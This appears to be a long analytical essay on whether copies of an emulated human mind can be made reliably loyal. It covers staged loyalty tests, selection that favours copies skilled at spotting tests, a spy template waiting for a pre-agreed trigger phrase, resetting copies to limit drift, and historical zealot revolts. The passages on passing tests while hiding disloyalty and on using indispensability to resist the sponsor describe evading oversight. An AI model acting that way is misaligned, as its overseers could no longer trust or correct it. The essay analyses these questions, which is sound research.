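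A sponsor could make a test very hard to distinguish from real work by saving the state of a working copy during an ordinary morning, starting a duplicate from that state, and sending a stranger to test only the duplicate. Everything the duplicate remembers from before the save really happened.

But this gives the sponsor a clan that behaves well because it may be under observation, which is not the commitment it wanted. The good behaviour would end as soon as a copy had proof that a situation was not a test. A coup might provide that proof if the copies could see that nobody was left to run tests. A rival could also arrange proof if the template was a spy, because he and his handlers could have agreed on a phrase before the scan. No staged approach would contain the phrase, so the copies would refuse every one, and all million would respond when a real agent used it.

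The sponsor can question ten thousand copies of a spy of this kind one after another, improving its approach each time, while each copy faces its first interrogation. No interrogator of a living person has had this advantage, and only one copy needs to let something slip. Repeated questioning seems to me the strongest use of saved states for detecting infiltrators, though it would not expose a man who has nothing to confess yet and will turn only when he is sure nobody is watching.

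Keeping the template ignorant of the tests would also reduce suspicion, but then he would not have agreed to what his copies will go through.

### Choosing the best actor by mistake

Shulman says that his proposed experiments for making copies more productive could also produce copies with trusted motivations. A sponsor might alter 10,000 copies and keep those that refuse every bribe. Some will refuse because the change made them more loyal, and others because it made them warier, or better at recognising a staged bribe. Picking the top scorer among many always brings some regression to the mean, and here the sponsor is also selecting for skill at passing tests, so the chosen copies will tend to be less loyal than they appear.

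Suppose unaltered copies take one bribe in 200. One alteration in 100 makes a copy incorruptible, one in 50 lets it spot every test, and the rest have no effect. Of the 10,000 altered copies, 100 are incorruptible, about 200 can spot every test, and about 65 of the other 9,700 pass 1,000 trials by luck. Fewer than three in ten of the copies that pass are the ones the sponsor wanted. Running more trials would eliminate the lucky copies but none of the test-spotters.

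The usual safeguard is to hold some tests back. A separate team designs staged situations of a different kind, and the sponsor uses them only once, after it has finished choosing. If the chosen copy fails and the sponsor goes back to altering copies and tries again, the held-back tests become part of the selection and are no longer an independent check. Emma's makers do this continually, adjusting and retesting her after every bad choice.

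A sponsor with a well-chosen template can mostly avoid the problem by leaving the template unaltered. Five human finalists are much less likely than 10,000 variants to include a master of deception by chance. But the sponsor then gives up the improvements that Shulman expected from experiments on copies, and one of the finalists may already be a skilled actor.

### An enemy with the same tools

Anyone who obtained a saved state of the clerk could run the same trials as the ministry, looking for a bribe that works, and would need to find only one that the ministry had missed. Suppose one staged conversation in 100,000 would turn him. A ministry that runs 10,000 conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of finding such a conversation. An enemy that runs a million will almost certainly find one, and can then use it on every copy that starts from that state.

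Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, lists illicit copying among the violations that an emulation could suffer without anyone detecting it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that much of a state's wealth might lie in the skills and knowledge of its digital minds, and that the state could lose it through a single act of piracy. They add that an attacker can take over a country's production by hacking or replacing its digital population, whereas massacring a human population destroys that production.

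Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation in general depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They find some reasons to expect that the computers running emulations can be kept secure. For a sponsor in particular, the value of its loyalty tests depends on keeping others from getting the saved state. An enemy without that state has to experiment on working copies, and any that refuse will report the attempt.

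If the saved state might leak, the sponsor's best response is to red-team it first, testing copies in many situations to find the weaknesses a rival would exploit. The sponsor has the state before anyone can steal it, so it has a head start and can spend as much on the search as a rival would. The search is unlikely to be complete, because people can invent new situations indefinitely. The sponsor can also replace the saved state from time to time, but the new one will come from the same man a little later and will keep most of his weaknesses.

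### What the tests do to the copies

In 2010 Shulman set aside the question of whether emulations have mental states. Bostrom and Shulman later proposed, very tentatively, that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious, and that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If they are right, 1,000 copies put through a staged bereavement would each feel real grief, even though nobody has died and no later copy will remember it. The 58 million one-hour trials needed for a trustworthy guard would then amount to more than 6,000 years of experience, much of it spent under threat or temptation.

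Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's makers plausibly wrong her, including destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her and watching her constantly. They reject the reply that her makers act in self-defence, because the makers created the danger. They also deny that pleasure given to one copy can make up for harm to another, since treating a later copy well does nothing for one that suffered earlier. They think it reasonable to put the probability that Emma has moral interests at 50 percent or more, and unreasonable on current evidence to put it below 1 percent. They argue that even a 1 percent probability would leave her makers with a great deal to justify.

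A sponsor could answer that releasing an untested clan into an army or a police force would be worse. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence and note that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by pointing to the benefit to their own group. The defence is stronger when the only alternative is an untested clan, but it cannot excuse a sponsor who could have hired people instead.

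Deleting a copy after a test may matter less than what happens to it during the test. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which a backup survives without its most recent memories, and that these seem less bad than ordinary death. A template with a broad view of survival would agree, and might not mind a copy being deleted after an hour-long bribery test. He might care a great deal about what happens to altered copies, since Shulman expects most alterations to do damage. BioEdge quotes Sandberg arguing that if we may not end the life of a sick person, we may not switch off an emulation in the same condition. He foresees large numbers of emulated "patients" who use up resources with no realistic hope of a cure.

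The sponsor's natural defence is that the template consented. He was a competent adult who knew the programme, and every copy wakes remembering that he said yes. This defence is stronger than any Emma's makers could offer. Bradley and Saad object that a company cannot get Emma's consent to the process that shapes her into someone who consents. The template, however, agrees before anyone has altered him.

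A copy that doesn't know it is in an experiment cannot ask to leave, as a human volunteer ordinarily can. The template can agree in advance to be deceived at some unspecified time, much as patients in drug trials agree that they may receive a placebo, but he is agreeing on behalf of thousands of later copies, each of which will go through the distress itself. His consent is also a weaker justification for testing altered copies, since they may no longer want what he wanted. Chomanski points out that no emulation can accept or refuse, before it exists, the extreme vulnerability that its makers impose on it. How much that counts against the sponsor depends on whether the template's choice was also the copy's choice, and people who disagree about personal identity will disagree about that too.

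Bostrom and Shulman think informed consent does not reliably protect such minds. One case that worries them is an unusually compliant person who copies himself into a huge exploited underclass because compliance is in demand. A sponsor that screens for readiness to be copied and deleted is looking for such a person. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the saved states of some early digital minds so that society can compensate them later, when it is safer to do so. A sponsor could likewise save each test copy when its trial ends instead of deleting it. The 2026 essay puts the data for one emulation's neural connections at three to five petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), so a thousand full copies would be a heavy burden to store, though storing only the changes since nine o'clock ought to take far less space. Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys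 the backups.

The sponsor also has a selfish reason to treat the test copies well. The working copies know that other copies were tested, because the template knew they would be. If the tests were cruel, the most conscientious working copies would have a grievance against the sponsor, whether they were altruists or loyal first to the clan.

A sponsor that wanted better evidence of consent could show a fresh copy the full record of the trials and ask whether it would agree to more. The copy has the template's values and would know what the trials involved, which the template could only imagine. But it also has good reason to suspect that the question is another loyalty test, and therefore to say yes.

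## Would a loyal template stay loyal once copied?

Even a perfect test of a saved state shows only how its copies behave soon after they start. A copy that works for ten years could change its mind in that time, and it will live through things that no human has. Research on living people shows how much adults change in ordinary circumstances and why committed members leave demanding groups, but nobody has studied how a mind reacts to being a copy.

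### How much adults change

Psychologists assess the stability of character by testing the same people twice, years apart, and correlating the two sets of scores. This correlation, called rank-order stability, measures how well people keep their places relative to one another. If five clerks all become more conscientious by the same amount between the ages of 30 and 37, their rank-order stability is 1, although each of them has changed. A value of 0 would mean that the first ranking did not help predict the second.

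Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 of these correlations from 152 studies and estimated the average over a gap of 6.7 years. The first two columns of the table give their estimates. The other two illustrate what would happen to a candidate who starts two standard deviations above average in loyalty, higher than about 98 percent of people, if loyalty behaves like an average personality trait.

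| Age at first test | Correlation after 6.7 years | Candidate's expected score after 6.7 years | Chance that the candidate has fallen below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 0.6 | 26% |
| College years | 0.54 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 50 to 70 | 0.74 | 1.5 | 1% |

These figures overstate how much people change, because someone who slept badly before one of the tests can get a different score without having changed. They still suggest that a sponsor should prefer a middle-aged template to a student.

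Newer research weakens that advice a little. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022) combined studies published after January 2005, covering 178,503 people, and found little evidence that rank-order stability rises after age 25. An older template would still have one advantage, because emotional stability kept increasing throughout life, and by more than earlier reviews had estimated. The same review found that narrow traits were less stable than broad ones. Attachment to a particular ministry is much narrower than conscientiousness, so it may well be less stable than assumed in the table.

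Stability also falls as the gap between tests grows. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compared teachers' ratings of schoolchildren with ratings of the same people 63 years later. The estimated correlations were 0.26 for stable moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness. Those for perseverance, self-confidence and two other traits were indistinguishable from zero. The margins of error were wide, and a 14-year-old's character is less settled than an adult's, so a template scanned at 50 would probably change less. But a sponsor planning to run copies for decades can't rely on seven-year figures.

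A person can also abandon a cause without any change in his personality. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports stability coefficients of 0.73 to 0.80 for adults' traits, but the finding in its title matters more to a sponsor. A careful, calm and unselfish man may keep all of these traits and still decide that the party is wrong.

### Why commitment ends

Windisch, Simi and colleagues (2017), in *Disengagement from Ideologically-Based and Violent Organizations*, reviewed 114 studies of people who had left terrorist groups, street gangs, cults, social movements or mainstream churches. Of the 36 studies on terrorism, 21 mentioned disillusionment, meaning that life in the group kept falling short of members' expectations. Twenty mentioned relationships with people such as friends, colleagues and neighbours, and 19 mentioned violence. In 14 of those 19, members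 had come to disapprove of the group's violence, and in the other five they had been its victims. Because these figures count studies rather than people, they don't show how often each reason led someone to leave.

*Why they leave*, a study of 87 autobiographies by members and former members of terrorist groups, comes closer to counting people. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the books described 185 periods of involvement, which means many of the writers had left at least once and then rejoined or joined another group. When they left by choice, the usual reasons were disillusionment with the group's strategy, leaders, members or daily life, and to some extent burnout. Loss of faith in the ideology played a part 29 percent of the time. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the least common reasons.

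Harris, Gringart and Drake (2018), in *Leaving ideological groups behind*, interviewed former members and concluded that a triggering event had made the group seem at odds with who they thought they were. *Pathways Out of Violent Extremism* (2026) found that some people left after humanising encounters with the outsiders they had been taught to hate. A study of British and Indonesian Islamists, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Push and Pull Factors in Disengagement from Islamic Extremist Organizations*, concluded that no single factor explains why people leave.

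All of these people gave their reasons afterwards, and some may prefer to remember that they left on principle. Even so, the evidence suggests that a sponsor should worry most about its own conduct. A copy that works alone until the ministry deletes it at five o'clock has no chance to marry, change career or make friends outside. The most committed members of terrorist groups were also the least likely to mention such attractions, though the study could not tell whether commitment had protected them. But a copy can still become disillusioned if what it finds differs from what it expected.

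A disillusioned copy also can't resign. Windisch's team distinguished disengagement (no longer taking part) from deradicalisation (no longer believing), and set aside 14 studies of people who had changed their beliefs but stayed active in their groups. A copy that lost its faith in the ministry would be in the same position. It would still be handling tax returns, and the ministry might see no change in its work.

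### What happens to a copy that never happened to the template

People who leave extremist groups have usually kept the same body and lived in the same world as everyone else. A copy would have to cope with several changes at once:

- It learns that it is a copy. The template could only guess what that would be like.
- It loses its body, and in most cases its family. If the scan killed the template, the copy remembers a marriage to a woman who is now a widow, and who may not want to hear from it.
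- It may run at a different speed. To a copy running a thousand times faster than a human brain, a reply that takes a minute to arrive takes nearly 17 hours.
- It sees what the sponsor does. The template may have known the ministry from its leaflets, or from one office. Copies throughout the ministry and the police would see the files.

There is no evidence on how any of these would affect loyalty, or even whether they would strengthen or weaken it. A copy that had lost everything except the cause might become more devoted to it.

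The sponsor could gather evidence by running some copies ahead of the rest. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects emulations to learn about their own futures by watching older copies in the same jobs, and a sponsor could watch those copies too. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would live through ten years in less than four days. A hundred such copies would show roughly when loyalty began to fail, and the sponsor could then question the disloyal ones. But the rest of the world would not speed up, so the copies' colleagues, orders and news would have to be simulated. The simulation would probably not reproduce the disappointments of working in the real ministry.

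### Deleting copies before they change

Shulman proposes replacing copies before they have time to change. The members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time, and the sponsor would replace each one with a fresh copy that had the same loyalties the old one started with.

To see how much this helps, suppose a copy has a 2 percent chance (an invented rate) of turning against the sponsor in each year it lives through. Eight hours is 1/1,095 of a year, so a copy that runs for eight hours has about one chance in 55,000 of turning.

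| How long each copy runs | Chance that it turns | Copies that turn, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 in 55,000 | 18 |
| 1 week | 1 in 2,600 | 390 |
| 1 year | 2% | 20,000 |
| 10 years | 18% | 183,000 |

The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the ministry has to keep replacing the short-lived copies. Suppose it has a million computers and runs three eight-hour copies on each of them every day. About 55 copies will turn each day, or 20,000 a year, which is as many as would turn among a million permanent copies in their first year. Resetting cuts the time a disloyal copy has to act to four hours on average, but it doesn't reduce the number that turn. At any moment about nine copies would be disloyal, compared with 20,000 at the end of a year without resets and 183,000 at the end of ten.

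Whether four hours is short enough depends on the job. A tax clerk could spoil some returns in that time, but a bodyguard could kill the president in a few seconds.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every hour. If loyalty wears away slowly, eight-hour copies will almost never turn and the table overstates the danger. If the risk is highest in the first hour, when the copy grasps what it is, resetting makes things worse, because the ministry puts three million fresh copies through that hour every day. The ministry could avoid this by letting one copy live with the shock for a month, checking that it has recovered, and then saving it as the source for later copies. Those copies would wake up already used to being copies.

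A further assumption is that copies turn independently. If the sponsor does something that could turn a copy, such as ordering the police to fire on a crowd, every copy that hears of it will react in much the same way. The 18 percent in the table might then be closer to the chance that the whole clan turns within ten years. Resetting offers some protection, since every copy has forgotten the shooting by the next morning, but the ministry would have to keep the news from them every day from then on.

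Speed also matters, because the risk depends on how much time the copy experiences. A copy running a thousand times faster than a human experiences about 11 months in an eight-hour shift. At 2 percent a year, about 18,000 in a million such copies would turn disloyal by the end of the shift. The ministry would have to delete a copy this fast after 29 seconds to get the same protection as deleting a human-speed copy after eight hours.

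Shulman points out that resets can also make copies forget what they have learned. Two governments that distrust each other could let each other's inspectors in if the inspectors regularly returned to a saved state, since neither government would need to fear that the inspectors would use what they had seen to plan an attack.

However, the copies cannot forget everything if the work is to continue. Tuesday's clerk needs to know which returns Monday's clerk found suspicious, so the copies will leave notes. A copy that turned disloyal on Monday afternoon could use the notes to tell its successors why. They would have good reason to believe it, since it would share their memories and judgement. The ministry could allow only standard forms, or have someone else read every note, but both would slow the work down.

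### What resetting preserves

Resetting an emulation to a saved state restores everything that was in it. If the template was a spy, each new copy is as loyal to his handlers as he was on the day of the scan. A living spy might grow fond of the ministry over ten years and confess, but a copy that the ministry resets every evening doesn't keep the experiences that might change his mind. A weakness that the tests missed will also still be there after 10,000 resets.

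Loyalty to a leader or a policy causes a different problem, because leaders and policies change and the saved state does not. Suppose engineers save the clerk in 2060, when he admires the president, and the president loses power in 2066. By 2070, living officials have had six years to notice the president's faults and four more to get used to the successor. A copy started in 2070 remembers nothing after 2060. Each morning somebody has to tell a new copy that the president it trusted has lost power. Each copy will be as upset as the last, and will have until five o'clock to come to terms with the news.

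The ministry could tell the copies nothing, or lie to them. This would work for a clerk whose job rarely touches politics, though the copies' beliefs about the world would become less accurate every year. It would work badly for a police officer, who has to talk to the public. Eventually the sponsor will want a newer saved state, which means letting some copy live long enough to learn, and therefore to change.

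### What the clan would fail to learn

In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that a clan made up of brief copies of one central mind may innovate much less. Workers usually improve by adapting to their own tasks, and they discover new methods along the way. Short-lived copies never develop these skills, and if copies live long enough to adapt, there may be no easy way to merge them into a single mind with all their skills. A million eight-hour copies gather more than 900 years of experience in a day, nearly all of which is lost when the ministry deletes them that evening.

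Hanson still expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs" in his book, to do most of the work in an emulation economy. They give up the chance to learn, but they cost two to three times less than copies that live on. For comparison, a worker who got 5 percent better every year would need about 14 years to double his output. Giving up the learning makes sense for checking tax returns but not for research, where finding out something new may take the researcher years.

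Shulman's own methods, saving a copy once it has learned something and starting the next round from the best performers, are a partial answer. A ministry could let one copy of the clerk work without interruption for a year, test it, save it, and start the whole clan from that saved state. Every copy would then have everything that one learned, and could read whatever the others had written down. The clan would still lose any skills that the other copies had learned but nobody could put into words.

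The sponsor could save more of what the copies learn by keeping several lines of them, each learning a different job. Ten lines would preserve ten sets of skills, but each line would drift separately. If each line has a 2 percent chance of turning each year and is never tested, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of the ten will turn within ten years. A turned copy would also do more harm than before, because a tenth of the clan would start from it every morning. Saving a new state carries the drift forward, which Shulman's resets were meant to prevent.

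Testing each new state before using it reduces the danger again. If the tests catch nine turned states in ten, the chance that a bad one enters service within ten years falls from 87 percent to about 18 percent for the ten lines, and is about 2 percent for a single line. Unlike any employer, the sponsor can put last year's clerk and this year's through the same staged situations and see where they differ. It should also compare each new state with the original, because ten small changes, none alarming, can add up to a large one. And it can keep the old states, so that it loses only a few years of learning if a line goes bad.

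Re-saving therefore answers much of Hanson's objection for routine work, where one copy can learn what all of them need to know. It helps less with work that depends on many people learning different things. A sponsor would probably run its clerks and guards for a day at a time and let a few scientists and negotiators live for years. Those few would know the most and would have had the most time to change their minds about the sponsor.

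## When do zealots turn on the sponsor who chose them?

Resetting a clan to its saved state can stop the copies from changing their minds, but the sponsor will still change its policies, and copies committed to the old policies may turn against it. Organisations nevertheless hire people who care about the work more than the organisations themselves do, and economists and political scientists have explained why. Their theories are about human officials, so applying them to copies is an inference.

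### Why employ people more committed than yourself?

Most officials earn the same whether they work hard or not. Canice Prendergast argues in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) that a government should therefore hire biased officials. The 2004 working-paper version gives the full reasoning. An official deciding whether a taxpayer cheated can study the file or glance at it, and the employer cannot tell which. Bonuses for careful work cost money, and an official who cares how the case turns out will work carefully for less.

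Whether an official's bias should favor the people they deal with depends on whether those people gain from accurate decisions. A heart patient wants surgery only if he needs it, so a doctor who cares about patients will want to get the diagnosis right. But a tax cheat benefits from a careless auditor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor handles 100 taxpayers, 50 of whom cheat, and that careful work raises the share of correct decisions from 60 to 90 percent for cheats and honest taxpayers alike. A cheat who escapes saves 100, and an honest taxpayer wrongly penalised loses 60. Careful work catches 15 more cheats, who lose 1,500, and spares 15 more honest people, who save 900. Taxpayers as a group lose 600, so an auditor who likes them has a reason to be careless and an auditor who dislikes them has a reason to be thorough. Complaints strengthen the effect, because if half of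 the wrong penalties would have been overturned on complaint anyway, careful work saves honest taxpayers only 450.

An official's bias helps the employer when the accurate answer is also the one the official finds satisfying. By this reasoning, a sponsor staffing a security service would look for a template who hates plotters more than the sponsor does.

The same jobs also attract zealots who oppose the sponsor's aims. In Prendergast's model, when pay is modest, opinions differ widely and officials have real discretion, the applicants come from both extremes. A benefits office that wants strict officials gets them, along with very generous people who apply to thwart the policy. People with mild views stay away. Higher pay brings them back, but it also attracts people who only want the money. Copying would give both extremes more reason to apply, since the successful candidate would decide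 every case in the country. Saboteurs would apply without any rival sending them, and if the sponsor picked one, every copy would be a saboteur.

In *Slackers and Zealots*, the political scientists Gailmard and Patty (2007) ask how a government can get its officials to become experts. They use "zealot" more loosely than elsewhere in this discussion, for any official who cares about policy outcomes, and call the others slackers. Expertise takes effort to acquire and is worth little to other employers, who pay better. Zealots will acquire it and stay in the job if the government lets them bend policy towards their own preferences. This discretion makes up for the effort and the lower pay, but slackers don't value it and so won't become experts.

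For example, a government wants the price of bread to stay at 100, but a good harvest would move it to 90 and a poor one to 110, each half the time. Only an official who has spent years learning the grain trade can predict which will happen. She wants a price of 103, to help farmers. If the government gives her a free hand, the price is always 103, which is 3 from the target instead of 10. If it forbids her to move the price by more than 10, she lowers it to 103 after a poor harvest but can only raise it to 100 after a good one, so the average distance from the target falls to 1.5. Either way, the government doesn't get an expert who aims at 100. Gailmard and Patty call expertise like hers "politicized competence", and in their model the only alternative is no expertise.

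For the arrangement to work, officials must expect to keep their jobs, or learning is not worth the effort. Events must be uncertain enough for expertise to matter. Pay must not be too far below what others offer. Officials and the government must not disagree too strongly, or the government will do better with clerks who have no discretion. Zealots must also not be too common. If the government expects every recruit to be one, it gives newcomers as much discretion as veterans, and the veterans have no reason to stay for lower pay.

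A sponsor can avoid some of this by saving a trained copy and starting every later one from that state, so it doesn't have to persuade each copy to learn. But discretion may be the only reward that works on copies chosen for their indifference to money and survival, and the sponsor has to keep granting it. Suppose the government decides to please the cities and aims for a price of 90. The gap between the price it wants and the price its bread experts want grows from 3 to 13, and it will want to take their discretion away. The officials in Gailmard and Patty's model would resign at that point, but copies cannot.

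The copies could disobey. Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* models an official who can exceed the limits set for her but loses something by doing so. A living official might obey because she fears dismissal. For a copy that accepts deletion, the main loss is the damage that discovery would do to its cause. While the gap is 3, the sponsor is a valuable ally and the copy has good reason to obey. When the gap is 13 and the sponsor is about to withdraw the copy's discretion, the copy has much less to lose.

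### The Ikhwan and the borders of Arabia

Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, had zealots among his soldiers. From about 1913, religious teachers settled Bedouin nomads in farming colonies and converted them to the strict Wahhabi form of Islam. The settlers called themselves the Ikhwan, or Brethren, and acted more from religious conviction than from loyalty to Ibn Saud. By the end of 1925, they had helped him conquer most of the Arabian Peninsula, including Mecca and Medina.

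The remaining neighbours, Iraq, Transjordan and Kuwait, were under British protection. Ibn Saud accepted borders with them and forbade raids, since he could not win a war against Britain. The Ikhwan saw no religious reason to stop at these borders. At a meeting in 1926 their leaders also criticised him for letting two of his sons visit "idolatrous lands" (Egypt and England), being lenient to Shia Muslims, taxing nomads, and allowing cars, telephones and the telegraph. Ibn Saud referred the complaints to religious scholars, who upheld several of them in January 1927 but also ruled that only the ruler could declare a holy war.

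In November 1927 about a hundred tribesmen attacked a police post at Busayya in Iraq and killed six policemen. The British air force bombed Ibn Saud's territory in response. More raids and failed negotiations followed until March 1929, when his army, which had machine guns, defeated the rebels at Sabilla and killed about 500 of them. The last leaders surrendered in January 1930.

The rebels' beliefs had hardly changed in fifteen years, and Ibn Saud's policy had matched theirs for as long as there was territory he could safely conquer. But the rebels also had economic and political grievances. The tribesmen lived partly by raiding, the Busayya post stood on grazing land that one rebel tribe used, and the leaders were losing their independence to a central state. Historians also treat the revolt as a struggle over authority. A template with little self-interest would not share the economic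 grievances, though he might feel the religious ones more strongly.

Ibn Saud survived because he had advantages that a sponsor with a single clan would lack. Other tribes fought for him, and British aircraft supported him. Only a minority of the Ikhwan rebelled, and many who shared their complaints stayed home. He could therefore punish the leaders and later take the rest into the force that became the Saudi National Guard.

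### The regiment that killed its master's heir

Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt from 1240 to 1249, relied on the personal loyalty of mamluks, or military slaves. He bought boys and young men from the Turkic peoples of the steppe north of the Black Sea and had them trained as soldiers. They had no family or tribe in Egypt and owed their position to him, and their closest ties were to him and to one another.

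The Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in November 1249, while a crusading army under Louis IX of France was invading Egypt. Aktay, who commanded the sultan's regiment of mamluks (slave soldiers), fetched the sultan's son Turanshah from Hasankeyf, in what is now south-eastern Turkey. The sultan had sent him there to keep him out of Egyptian politics. By the time Turanshah took command, the mamluks had beaten the crusaders at al-Mansura. He gave posts to followers he had brought with him, and chroniclers report that he threatened the regiment when drunk. Its officers killed him on 2 May 1250, and mamluks went on to rule Egypt until 1517.

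Al-Salih's former mamluks remained attached to him even after killing his son, and went on calling themselves "al-Salihi" after him. Their loyalty to him didn't extend to his son, and he had made this worse by keeping his son away from them.

Self-interest also explains much of what the officers did, because Turanshah's appointments threatened their careers. Copies have no careers to protect, but clan loyalty would give them a similar reason to resist a new president, who might well want to replace a clan devoted to his predecessor. Turanshah might also have won the regiment over in time, but a president could not win over copies that are reset every morning.

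### Harm that stops short of revolt

A loyal clan can cause its sponsor trouble without rebelling, for example by filing false reports that the copies themselves believe. Prendergast's model rules this out by assuming that the employer can always obtain whatever information the official has gathered, so bias affects only how hard the official looks. In practice, copies in a land registry who are devoted to land reform will have to interpret ambiguous evidence, and they may blame failed farms on bad weather and credit the reform for thriving ones. A minister who doubted such a report would normally ask for a second opinion, but another copy reading the same file would probably reach the same conclusion.

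Zealots may also take risks that the sponsor would refuse. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's own inhabitants. This would be a catastrophe for a population of self-concerned individuals, but for a superorganism it would resemble the ordinary deletion and replacement of copies, because the survivors could build new computers from the spoils of war and fill them with new copies. He concludes that such a society could be much more willing to risk massive casualties.

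Unlike the copies, the sponsor and the other people in the country couldn't be restarted from a saved state. If the sponsor's generals and advisers are all copies that care little about their own deletion, their advice may understate the harm a war would do. This depends on the template, since an altruist might readily accept her own deletion and still be horrified by other people's deaths. A devoted officer can also start a conflict on a small scale, as the tribesmen at Busayya did.

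Disputes over purity are harder to predict. The Ikhwan objected to telephones and to a prince's travels, which had little to do with why Ibn Saud needed the Ikhwan. Copies could also quarrel among themselves if the sponsor let some live for years in different jobs. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that evolution and human organisations both achieve much more shared loyalty on small scales, such as a team, than on large ones, such as a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may drift apart. Copies in the border police and copies in the tax office might accuse each other of betraying the template.

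Unlike a human sect, a clan can bring back its founder to settle an argument over which faction has stayed faithful. Somebody could start a fresh copy from the original saved state, show it both sides and ask it to judge. The sponsor might not like the answer, because the copy could decide that both factions were faithful and that the sponsor had changed.

### Why the sponsor cannot easily replace the clan

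The trouble gets worse as the sponsor comes to depend on the clan. If copies of one template fill the army, the civil service and the police, with perhaps one copy for every other resident, as Shulman suggests, they will hold nearly all the government's working knowledge, and the sponsor will have nobody to send against them.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, an official takes a risk by learning a job-specific skill, since she may spend years on something that only one employer values. Once she has learned it, the employer depends on her too, because nobody else can do her job. Both would lose if she left, so both have a reason to be moderate. A clan that accepts deletion has less to lose, so most of the risk falls on the sponsor.

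Suppose a ministry can function for one month without its copies and would need a year to train replacements. The copies could then refuse any order that mattered less to the ministry than avoiding eleven months of collapse. They would not need to threaten anyone, because the minister would already understand the consequences of losing them. Running replacements at a thousand times human speed would cut a year of training to about nine hours and remove most of the copies' advantage. But the sponsor would need a second template it already trusted, training material that the first clan had not written, and computers that the first clan did not operate.

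Turanshah had no force to match the regiment that had just defeated the crusaders, whereas Ibn Saud had never let the Ikhwan become his whole army, so he had other soldiers when they turned on him.

### A thousand people and a thousand copies

A disloyal template makes every copy disloyal. Suppose that 1,000 guards each have a 1 percent chance of being disloyal. On average, ten will be disloyal whether they are copies of one person or different people with independent loyalties. But there is a 1 percent chance that all the copies are disloyal, so a mass revolt is much more likely among them than among independent guards. These figures are illustrative.

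| Outcome | 1,000 different people | 1,000 copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is disloyal | 1 in 23,000 | 99 percent |
| At least 100 are disloyal | less than 1 in 10^60 | 1 percent |
| All are disloyal | 1 in 10^2000 | 1 percent |

A group of different people will almost certainly include a few traitors, but it will almost certainly not revolt en masse. The traitors also work beside 990 loyal colleagues who might report them. A group of copies of one person will probably include no traitors, but if one copy is disloyal, nobody around it will report it.

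Whether a clan is the better choice depends on how much more damage a revolt does than scattered treachery. Suppose each lone traitor costs the sponsor $1 million, so ten cost $10 million. A 1 percent chance of a revolt costs the same on average if the revolt would do $1 billion of damage. A tax office would probably lose less than that, so it might reasonably prefer the clan. A head of state choosing bodyguards would not, since he would lose everything in a revolt.

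Both columns describe extreme cases. Real guards talk to one another, share officers and grievances, and sometimes mutiny together, so the chance that 100 of them turn is far higher than the table shows. Copies could diverge once they start work, and some might turn while others don't. The table fits best when the fault was already in the template at the scan, and less well when copies turn because of later events, unless the same event reaches all of them.

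Copies also give less warning. Suppose the sponsor makes one compromise a year for ten years. If it has 1,000 different believers whose breaking points are spread evenly across the ten compromises, the first one loses 100 believers, and the sponsor can see the problem and stop. Copies that all break at the sixth compromise give no sign for five years, and then the whole clan turns at once. Ibn Saud had nearly three years between the list of complaints and the battle at Sabilla, partly because his followers disagreed about how much they would put up with.

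But the sponsor can test one template far more thoroughly than anyone can test a thousand guards, so the template's chance of being disloyal should be much lower than 1 percent. Suppose 1 percent of templates are disloyal before testing, and the tests pass every loyal template but only one in 100 disloyal ones. Then about one in 10,000 of the templates that pass is disloyal, and the clan is the better choice, on average, unless a revolt would do more than $100 billion of damage.

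The reply is weaker if some disloyal templates can pass every test, as a spy who waits for an agreed phrase would. If one disloyal template in ten is like this, about one in 1,000 of the templates that pass will be disloyal no matter how many tests the sponsor adds, and the break-even damage falls to about $10 billion.

Zealots are also hard to screen because they can be entirely loyal when the sponsor tests them. The Ikhwan would have passed any fair test of loyalty while Ibn Saud was still conquering. Staged announcements of a peace treaty or a new tax could reveal some breaking points, but only over policies the sponsor had thought of. Ibn Saud might have foreseen a quarrel over borders when the first Ikhwan colonies formed, but he probably would not have thought to test their reaction to the telephone.

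## What dangers would a zealous clan pose to everyone else?

At Busayya, Ikhwan tribesmen killed six policemen who had played no part in the quarrel between the Ikhwan and Ibn Saud. A zealous clan could likewise do most of its harm to people who never chose it, even while serving its sponsor perfectly.

Nobody can study such a clan, so the evidence comes from fanatical human movements. David Althaus and his co-authors collect much of it in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) and describe three features they think history's most destructive ideologies shared.

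One feature of fanaticism is absolute certainty about facts and about right and wrong. Fanatics believe they have found an authority that cannot be mistaken, such as a holy book, a party or a leader, and they treat doubt as wicked. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, said that "the Führer is always right". Another feature is dividing humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", who may include people with nearly the same beliefs. Stalin, for example, executed the followers of Trotsky, a fellow communist. The last feature is a willingness to use any means, including mass killing.

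Certainty, hatred and willingness to use violence are all matters of degree, and the danger is greatest when all three are strong. The essay imagines a "Bayesian Nazi" who is never completely certain and so might change his mind if the evidence went against him. Someone who hates nobody has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but will not use violence does much less harm.

A zealot need not have all three features. A clerk may be so devoted to the tax ministry that he neglects his own interests, refuses to compromise and dismisses contrary evidence, yet hate nobody. The danger he poses to outsiders depends on what he is devoted to and what he would do for it.

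### Strong conviction without fanaticism

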